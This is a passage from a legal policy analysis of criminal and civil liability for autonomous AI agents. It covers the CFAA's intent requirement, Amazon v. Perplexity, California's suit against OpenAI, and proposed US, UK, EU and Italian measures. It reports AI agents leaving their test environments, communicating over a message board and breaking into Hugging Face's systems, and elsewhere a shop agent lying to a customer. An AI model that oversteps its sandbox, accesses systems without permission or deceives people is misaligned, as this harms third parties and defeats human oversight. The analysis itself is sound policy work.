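Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, offers an answer to the problem of intent. He told Johnson that the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know its model was capable of this. After "a second or third or fourth", he said, that excuse is no longer available, and another intrusion would be at least knowing.

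The facts give this argument some support. An OpenAI team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, more than a month before the Hugging Face intrusion. The company dealt with a related security problem on 5 July and then restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July problem did not know about the message board or understand how much the agents were communicating. California alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

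But knowing that agents sometimes escape is different from knowing that a particular agent will enter a particular company's computers. A car hire firm knows that some of its customers will speed this weekend, but nobody would say that the firm knowingly speeds. The firm's knowledge becomes more incriminating as it becomes more specific, for example if the firm hires a car to a man who has just said he will race it.

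The word "intentionally", which Congress put into the access offence in 1986, is also stricter than "knowingly". A Senate committee explained that it wanted to punish deliberate intrusions, not mistaken or careless ones. A company that runs a risky test for the fourth time may be very careless, but it still hopes the agents will stay within the test.

Companies disclosed many of these incidents weeks or months after they happened, so an intrusion announced in September may have happened before the company had learned from the events of July. A prosecutor would have to establish what the people in charge knew on the day each test began.

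Under the current CFAA, repetition mainly strengthens the part of the case that was already easiest to prove. It would matter much more under an offence that punished recklessness about the access itself.

It also changes what companies write down. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, along with the risk assessment and the names of those who approved it, so that they can use the analysis to answer an accusation of recklessness. The advice is sensible, but the same document could show a jury that the company foresaw exactly what happened. A company whose lawyers worry about this might prefer to keep no record. The Law Commission noticed the same bad incentive with unchecked AI messages to investors.

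### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

No court has ruled on whether the Hugging Face intrusion was a crime. The closest appeal ruling concerns shopping by AI agents, a much milder use.

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant, which can find and buy things on Amazon for a user logged in to their own account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Amazon had told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Perplexity declined to label the Assistant's traffic in a way that would have let Amazon identify and block it. Amazon tried technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter, then sued in November 2025 under the CFAA and a similar California law.

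On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, although she thought the question was close. She held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission, whatever Amazon's customers had agreed to (Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026)). She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which Facebook users had willingly shared their logins with another company. The Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could still shut the company out, and that the company's continued access after a cease-and-desist letter was unauthorised (summarised in Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026)).

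A court soon put the injunction on hold while Perplexity appealed (Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026)). At the hearing, the judges seemed unsure which comparison to use. Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the 1986 law was "not really built" to consider AI, and asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" (Stockopedia).

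On 4 August the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction. It held that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers, so it did not consider whether Perplexity had permission. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains the court's reasoning.

The browser runs on the user's own machine and fetches a page from Amazon. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction such as where to click next. The browser then sends the resulting request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never communicate with Amazon's, so Perplexity did not gain entry directly.

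The court also rejected Amazon's alternative argument that Perplexity had gained entry *through* the Assistant. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, a word that covers people and companies but not software. The judges wrote that the Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person", and that the customer was the one using it.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* partly because the judges in that case had focused on authorization and assumed that there had been access. It found a 2022 case more helpful, in which a judge had held that a browser extension did not access Facebook's servers when it collected data Facebook had already sent to the user's computer.

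The rule of lenity gave the court a further reason, and as in the Massachusetts wiretap case, it applied even though nobody faced prison. The judges were particularly worried that if Perplexity was an intruder, a customer who asked it to buy washing powder might be guilty of helping it break in.

EFF, a digital rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position, called the result legally and technically right. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, describing the Assistant as "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place (MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026)).

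The judges were careful to keep the ruling narrow. "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," they wrote (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, and they noted in a footnote that Amazon can still control how its customers use the site through its terms of service. They sent the case back to the lower court.

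The outcome seems right. Perplexity's customers were shopping in their own accounts, which is very different from hacking, and Amazon can cancel the account of anyone who breaks its terms. But the reasoning depends heavily on where the request to Amazon comes from. Perplexity's servers were choosing the clicks. If they had also sent those clicks directly to Amazon, Perplexity might have lost, even though the customer's purchase and Amazon's complaint would have been the same. WSGR Data Advisor therefore advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the sites their agents visit. The Prestel ruling depended on a similar design detail.

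The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, adds that the ruling does not say how much of the work a company can do before it becomes the one acting.

### When no user asked for the access

The Ninth Circuit could say that the customer accessed Amazon because the customer wanted to, but nobody at OpenAI wanted to access Hugging Face.

The ruling does help prosecutors a little. OpenAI's agents were running on OpenAI's systems, and at least some of their requests reached the internet through a server that the company hosted. OpenAI therefore lacks Perplexity's best fact, which was that Perplexity's computers never connected to Amazon's. If an agent is only a tool, then OpenAI's tool entered Hugging Face, and "whoever" covers a company like OpenAI. A court could reasonably find that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, and OpenAI plainly had no permission to do so.

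But treating the agent as a tool also means that its reasoning cannot count as the guilty mind. The agent that called the attack "arguably unauthorized" had roughly the knowledge that the CFAA requires of a human intruder. In an employee's notebook, that remark would be powerful evidence. If a tool produced it, it is closer to an error message, which may show what the operator could have found out but not what the operator intended. The court did not answer Hinderaker's question about whether an agent ever has intent, because it did not need to.

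An ordinary user's agent can break into a system without the CFAA applying to the user, the developer or the agent. Suppose someone asks an agent in their browser for some public school statistics, and the agent breaks into the portal's private records to get them, much as the models in Kovacs' report did. The requests come from the user's machine, so the user is the one who accessed the portal under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. But the user is not guilty, because they meant to visit only the public pages. The developer did not access anything if its own servers never contacted the portal. The agent is not a person, so the CFAA does not apply to it either.

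Blaming the judges for this would be unfair, since Amazon's complaint raised no such issue, and Ropes & Gray thinks they left open the question of agents that act with greater autonomy. The rule of lenity would still make it difficult for a later court to fill the gap by interpretation. If applying the statute to a shopping agent required a "novel interpretation", applying it to an operator who never wanted the access would require a bolder one.

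California's computer-access law may be more useful to claimants. It covers anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses "or causes to be accessed" a computer. An operator who starts an agent and leaves it running arguably causes what it does, and Kajunju's argument about repetition is stronger where the statute requires knowledge instead of intention. *LASST v OpenAI*, a suit brought under this law, may test these points. The Ninth Circuit treated Amazon's California claim as depending on the federal one, but it focused on who accessed the site or caused the access, and in the Hugging Face case the obvious candidate is OpenAI. The law lets the owner or lessee of the computer or data sue, so a claimant other than Hugging Face would have to show that its own data was involved or find another basis for suing.

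British law has much the same gap as the CFAA, because the Computer Misuse Act's access offence also requires deliberate intrusion. The Act's impairment offence accepts recklessness and treats causing an act as doing it, which fits an operator who starts an agent. But recklessness is enough only for the impairment itself. The defendant must still know that the act is unauthorised, and an operator can hardly know this without knowing that the act is happening.

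The UK's AI Security Institute, the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, had its own incident in July, in which agents acted against real people. Hacking law would protect those people only if the agents also interfered with a computer. For anything else, a victim would have to rely on harassment or fraud law, which is itself hard to apply when no person intended the act.

### What governments have done

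On 2 June, a month before the agents reached Hugging Face, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Most of the order concerns protecting government networks and working with companies on security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases in which someone "utilizes AI" to break into or damage a computer. It specifically mentions "employing AI agents" to get data unlawfully for a criminal purpose.

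The order creates no new offences. It relies on the existing offences of identity fraud, hacking and wire fraud, as the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) notes. A president can tell prosecutors which cases to pursue first, but cannot remove the word "intentionally" from a statute. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate what the order did when they say that it and the intrusions together expose companies to liability that did not exist a few months earlier. The order's verbs, "utilizes" and "employs", also suggest that it targets criminals who use agents to break in, rather than these companies, and the CFAA already covered such criminals.

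By mid-October nobody had been charged over the intrusions, according to Mills. Some experts Johnson interviewed suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could act instead by treating an agent's hacking as an unfair or deceptive business practice, which would not require proof of a guilty mind.

State attorneys general have moved faster. Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird leads a coalition of mostly Republican-led states that has demanded records from OpenAI on its unreleased models, safety policies and testing. The coalition's letter warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that failing to preserve documents could lead to sanctions (Forkast). According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the states believe the model ran without adequate safeguards or oversight. Australian and European authorities have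 also been making inquiries.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta's complaint alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, which under California law includes unlawful and unfair business practices. It does not rely on hacking law. The state claims the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*).

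Foreseeability would not be enough for a CFAA conviction, but it is useful in a civil case about how a company runs its business. The state does not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to leave the test. It can also raise issues that hacking law does not cover, such as whether OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and whether it obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages.

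OpenAI told CNBC that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the organisations affected. It also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI laboratory has found. That objection has some force, since Anthropic's models also entered other organisations' systems. It is a weaker answer to the claim about subpoenas, which concerns what OpenAI itself did afterwards.

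California is seeking a court order against the practices, compensation for those who lost money, and civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the penalties would be up to $200,000 per defendant. That is a very small sum for OpenAI, so the court order is the part of the case that could change how it tests its models.

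## Which new offences and duties are proposed for autonomous AI, and would they last?

California's suit against OpenAI avoids hacking law, which requires an intention that nobody at the company seems to have had. Lawmakers who want to fill that gap can lower the mental element of the hacking offence, make companies pay for harm whether or not anyone was at fault, remove obstacles to ordinary lawsuits, or give a named company duties and punish it for neglecting them.

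Congress had passed none of the federal bills on the subject by early December 2026. Unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them. At a hearing on 2 December, House Democrats promised investigations and new rules from January, according to *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026).

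### Lowering the mental element of hacking

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Chris Murphy (Democrat) announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, described the bill as introduced, but LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, reported only plans to introduce it.

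Accounts of the mental element differ too. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley wanted AI firms to be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives a more detailed summary with separate tests:

- An operator would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew that their agent would "recklessly" cause damage or loss through hacking.
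- A developer would be liable in the same ways if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

If that summary is accurate, the operator test needs redrafting. Software cannot be reckless in the legal sense, and an operator who knows that an agent will cause damage is close to intending it. A clearer test would be whether the *operator* was reckless, as Hawley's own description suggests.

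The developer test has a different problem. "Should have known" describes negligence, which is a lower standard than recklessness. Under a negligence standard, a developer could commit a crime by failing to notice a risk. But that standard also removes an incentive to stay ignorant. A company that never tests its model for hacking ability can deny being reckless, but it may still have to explain why it did not find out what the model could do.

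In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI knew that its models could hack because it was testing that ability, so a trial under the developer test would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. The bill would also help where someone asks an agent for public school statistics and it breaks into private records. The user would still be innocent, but the developer could be liable for releasing the agent without adequate safeguards.

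Most of the difficult cases would therefore depend on the phrase "reasonable safeguards", as they have depended on "authorization" in hacking law. The new phrase has one clear advantage, which is that courts judge reasonableness by a common standard that can rise as safety methods improve, whereas every website owner can set their own conditions for authorization. Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 relies on a similar idea. Under the Act, an employer commits a crime by exposing the public to health or safety risks that it was reasonably practicable to avoid, and that duty has lasted for half a century.

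However, British employers can consult inspectors and official codes of practice to find out what their duty requires. AI developers have fewer settled standards, so an early defendant might not learn what was reasonable until the verdict. A separate House bill could help. In September, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed new security standards for AI agents (Sabin, 2026, *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents*). A criminal law that referred to published standards would give fairer warning, though someone would have to keep them up to date.

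Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who doubted that the current CFAA covers these intrusions, also doubts that amending it would help. He told Johnson that laws of this kind are supposed to be "technology neutral". The CFAA has covered worms without naming them, so a clause about AI agents would look odd there.

But Congress could fill the gap without mentioning AI. It could criminalize running a program while knowing of a serious and unjustified risk that it will break into other people's computers, if the program then does so. That would cover a worm, a badly configured security scanner and an AI agent. The drafters would need to define "break into" as getting past a technical barrier. Otherwise a search engine's operator could commit the offence by collecting public pages from a site whose terms forbid it, and courts would again have to settle disputes about authorization.

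### Paying without fault

In September, the law professor Paul Ohm asked senators to consider *strict liability* where AI agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Under this standard, a claimant has to prove that the defendant caused the harm, but not that they were careless. Ohm thinks existing law may already offer some remedies, but expects "a lot of confusing case law" unless Congress passes a clear statute.

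LaCasse reports that Ohm also suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the CFAA when an agent commits a cyberattack. Hacking victims can already sue under that Act, so a new right to sue would achieve little against accidental intrusions unless Congress also dropped the requirement that access be intentional.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) has proposed strict liability for developers and some deployers when someone attacks critical infrastructure or uses biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. It points out that attackers often have too little money to compensate victims, and that Congress has already imposed strict liability for releases of hazardous substances. This argument is strongest for disasters and applies less well to the Hugging Face intrusion, where the company that ran the agents can afford to pay.

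Ohm's version might not cover that intrusion anyway, because nobody was hurt and a platform for sharing AI models may not count as critical infrastructure. Lawyers would argue about the meaning of "critical infrastructure" instead of reasonable care. That term is better to argue about than "authorization", because a regulator can publish a list of covered facilities before anything goes wrong.

Two other proposals are broader. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

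The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and that most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

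The main objection to strict liability is that it could discourage the tests that reveal dangerous behaviour. Suppose a laboratory takes every precaution a court would expect, but its agents still have a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and doing $200 million of damage. The expected damage is $200,000 per test. Under a negligence rule the laboratory would pay none of this, so it might run a test worth only $50,000 to it. Under strict liability it would run only tests worth more than $200,000 to it.

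Strict liability would usefully discourage tests that a laboratory runs to advertise a high score. But it would discourage safety tests just as much, even though a safety test may be worth far more to the public than to the company that pays for it.

The objection is weaker for the tests that went wrong in 2026. Johnson reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, partly blames the intrusions on companies deliberately lowering their guardrails during testing. To measure how well a model can hack, a company may have to switch off the model's refusals, but it does not have to leave the test connected to the internet. Representative Maxwell Frost argued at the December hearing that companies cannot call their models too strong to control "if they leave gaps in their own systems". Better containment would lower the amount a laboratory could expect to pay without reducing the number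 of tests.

### Making ordinary lawsuits easier

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, argue that existing liability law works better than new regulation. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if creators are "liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, though, his words support something like the CLAIM Act, because existing law often makes creators liable only if they were careless or sold something defective.

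In the same report Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, warned that an AI agent might do something a person could be prosecuted for, and that current law might hold nobody liable. This is probably too pessimistic about civil cases, because negligence claims are flexible. But a victim would still have to find out what precautions the company took, and the company holds most of that evidence.

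The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. The announcement from Hawley's office, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025), compares a harmful AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child, whose parents can then sue the manufacturer. The bill has separate sections on developers and deployers and would create a federal right to sue (Senate Judiciary Committee, *AI LEAD Act*).

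Product liability suits a chatbot that a company sells to families. It is less useful when an agent escapes during development, because it normally covers things that a company has sold or supplied. Some of the models that attacked other organisations in 2026 were unreleased. A law limited to "products" could therefore exclude some of the most dangerous systems when their makers know least about them.

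California has already made a smaller change. Since January 2026, a law called AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Rutherford (2026) discusses this law and the CFAA in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, which warns organisations whose agents can reach outside networks.

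AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that the agent acted by itself, but it creates no new claim. They can still argue that something else caused the harm or that nobody could have foreseen it, and the argument about foreseeability is often much the same as the one the law bars. The law should still last well, because it does not depend on how an agent works. Its definition of AI is broad enough to include a spam filter, which does little damage in a law that only removes a bad defence but would be much more worrying in a criminal offence.

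The European Union has gone further for consumers with its revised Product Liability Directive, which expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt it. Claimants do not have to prove negligence. Courts can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. They must also consider the product's ability to keep learning after release when deciding whether it was defective.

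However, only human beings can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to property or loss of data that is not used professionally. Hugging Face could not use it, and neither could a laptop buyer who had only lost money. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a companion proposal that would have made negligence claims over AI easier.

### Naming a responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most developed criminal law model. The government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. A company must then take responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge" and is generally immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals them to take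 over, the immunity ends after a set period.

The Act assigns responsibility before the journey, so nobody has to establish what the car intended. If the car drives badly, the regulator can fine the company or withdraw authorisation. Criminal punishment is mainly for human conduct that courts already understand. A company commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the maximum sentence is much heavier if someone then dies or is seriously injured.

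The immunity would not have protected Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver in the Uber crash in Arizona, because her job was to watch the road. Under the British Act, a car that needs such a person is not travelling autonomously. A company could therefore keep an employee legally exposed by describing the car as needing supervision, but it could then no longer legally tell customers that they can stop watching the road.

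It is too early to tell whether the Act will last, since the government does not expect its full scheme to be in force until 2027. Its safety standard is promising, however, because it does not depend on particular sensors or software. Safety principles under the Act must aim for cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

AI agents would be harder to authorise than cars. A car has one task, which the law already regulates in detail, and it has a number plate. An agent may book a holiday, write a contract and search for security flaws on the same afternoon, so no single test could show that it acts safely and legally. Legislatures could still copy two parts of the scheme for cars, the responsible company and the offence of withholding information. 葉 reports Ohm's testimony that the law does not require AI companies to report hacks of their frontier models, and Liu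 reports that Senator Andy Kim worried at the same hearing that many incidents never become public. An offence of hiding a serious incident would address this. Prosecutors would look for a person who decided to stay silent, so they would not have to prove a state of mind in the software.

The White House has asked AI companies to report incidents, but it has not made failing to report an offence and cannot do so through statements alone. In October its new Super Intelligence Force told the companies that "delayed notification" of incidents would "not be tolerated", as Stanciuc reports. A week or so earlier, AI executives had signed safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding" (Roll Call).

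Some of the American bills would impose more specific duties:

- The SAFE AI Act would require companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and to disclose how they use AI to conduct research autonomously, with civil penalties for violations (Johnson).
- The AI Kill Switch Act would require them to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).
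- Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, which Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says Warner formally introduced on 21 July, would create a registry of trusted agents. It would also require agents to show websites that they have "valid authorization", according to a summary from the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026).

Warner's phrase would revive the argument in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, where the shopper had authorised the agent but Amazon had not. Unless the final text explains whose permission counts, courts will have to decide that themselves, as they spent decades doing in hacking law.

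Any law that sets a penalty per violation must also define what counts as one violation. About 700 agents took part in compromising Hugging Face and took roughly 17,000 actions, according to testimony that Liu describes. At $2,500 per violation, the figure in California's suit, the penalty would be $2,500 if the whole intrusion counted as one violation, $1.75 million if each agent counted, and $42.5 million if each action did. The number of agents reflects how a company divided up the work more than how much harm it caused.

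### Enacted laws that still need a guilty person

Under Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026, a company can now be guilty of any offence, whether or not it involves AI, that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. The rule previously covered only economic crimes. The change helps prosecutors if a director orders an AI agent to harass a rival, but not when no senior manager is guilty, which is the usual difficulty with autonomous agents. The Act's main provision on chatbots lets ministers make regulations, so how long it lasts will depend on what they write.

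Italy's AI law of September 2025 allows courts to increase a sentence, normally by up to a third, if someone commits a crime using an AI system. The increase applies if the system was an "insidious means", made it harder for the victim or the authorities to defend against the crime, or made the consequences worse. Minor uses of AI, such as correcting the spelling in a fraudulent email, do not meet these conditions.

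The Italian provision shares a weakness with other laws that name a technology: a criminal who does the same harm with ordinary software avoids the heavier sentence. It also applies only when a court has convicted a person of an offence. The same law required the government to prepare a more relevant offence of failing to adopt security measures for AI systems, where the failure endangers life, public safety or the security of the state. That offence could cover negligence as well as intention, and because it would punish a human failure, it could apply even if nobody wanted the AI to do harm.

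### Two cases under each law

The table applies each measure to the Hugging Face intrusion and to the shop whose agent lied about a laptop battery, assuming the measure had been in force where the events happened. The answers for the American bills are tentative because their wording may change.

| Measure | Term most likely to be disputed | Hugging Face intrusion | Lie about the battery |
|---|---|---|---|
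| AI Agent Accountability Act | "Reasonable safeguards" | Probably covered | Not covered, as nobody hacked anything |
| Ohm's strict liability | "Critical infrastructure" | Probably not covered | Not covered |
| CLAIM Act | Whether the AI caused the harm | Probably covered | Possibly covered |
| SAFE AI Act | "Unintended" action | Probably covered | Possibly covered |
| AI LEAD Act | "Product" | Doubtful for unreleased models | Possibly covered |
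| California's AB 316 | "Autonomously" | Helps only if another claim applies | The same |
| EU Product Liability Directive | "Defective" | Not covered, as the victim is a company | Not covered, as the buyer lost only money |
| Italian sentencing increase | "Insidious means" | Not covered without a guilty person | The same |

Most of the proposals were responses to hacking. A law about computer intrusion would not apply to the lie about the battery, although that is a more ordinary event. If Congress writes one offence for agents that hack, it may later have to write others for agents that deceive, harass or manipulate markets, much as Parliament added one offence after another for intimate images.

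A general offence of carelessly running an AI agent would avoid that series, but it would probably be too broad. It could criminalise a family whose agent orders the wrong medicine, or a small shop that trusted a reputable supplier. Limiting the offence to serious harms and obvious risks would help, but judges and juries would then have to decide which harms were serious and which risks were obvious.

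### Who would bear the cost of getting it wrong?

Developers of *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are most at risk from a requirement for "reasonable safeguards". Users can remove the safety limits from a downloaded model, and the developer cannot suspend a copy on someone else's computer. A strict reading of the AI Kill Switch Act could therefore make open release impossible. 葉 reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models, arguing that they strengthen cyber defence and transparency.

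Exempting these developers entirely would leave a large gap, because a criminal looking for a hacking tool would choose an exempt model. A better rule would judge the developer by what it knew when it released the model, including how easily others could remove the safeguards. The person who later removes them and runs the agent would usually deserve prosecution more. This rule would not require a shutdown button that is impossible to build, though some critics could still object that a developer might have to withhold a very capable model.

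Representative Eric Burlison, a Republican, objects that Congress should first show where existing law is inadequate. He pointed to laws against fraud, theft and unauthorised computer access, according to White in *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. His demand is fair, and one inadequacy is that the CFAA requires intentional access, a requirement that stronger enforcement cannot remove.

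Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit, also wants to start with existing law, especially the Federal Trade Commission's powers over unfair and deceptive business practices. But Chilson's account of the intrusions is close to the argument for a new duty. He told the December hearing that people "designed the sandboxes, issued the credentials, set the objectives", and that the law can require them to take reasonable care in those choices (Johnson). If current law gave developers too little reason to avoid catastrophes, Chilson would consider "a clearly defined duty to reasonably mitigate grave risks", White reports. So Chilson and Hawley disagree partly about when to write new law and about whether careless people should face prosecution or only civil enforcement.

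Other Republicans worry that new liability would let China overtake American companies. Senator Joni Ernst said China would not pause if the United States did, while Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that a government that restricts the internet so tightly would tolerate uncontrolled agents (Liu). Gallego's reply is sensible, but it does not settle how much American law would slow development, which depends on the measure. Strict liability for all harm could cost a laboratory far more than reporting an incident, which costs very little.

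Burlison also objected that a rule might take two or three years to develop, by which time the technology would "probably look entirely different". The aircraft amendment of 1945 took fourteen years but was still useful because people were still stealing aeroplanes. Agents may change faster than aeroplanes did, so a bill that defines them by their present design could be obsolete before it takes effect. A duty not to run software recklessly, or not to hide a serious incident, would be much less likely to become outdated in three years, though it would come too late for anyone whose systems an agent entered in the meantime.
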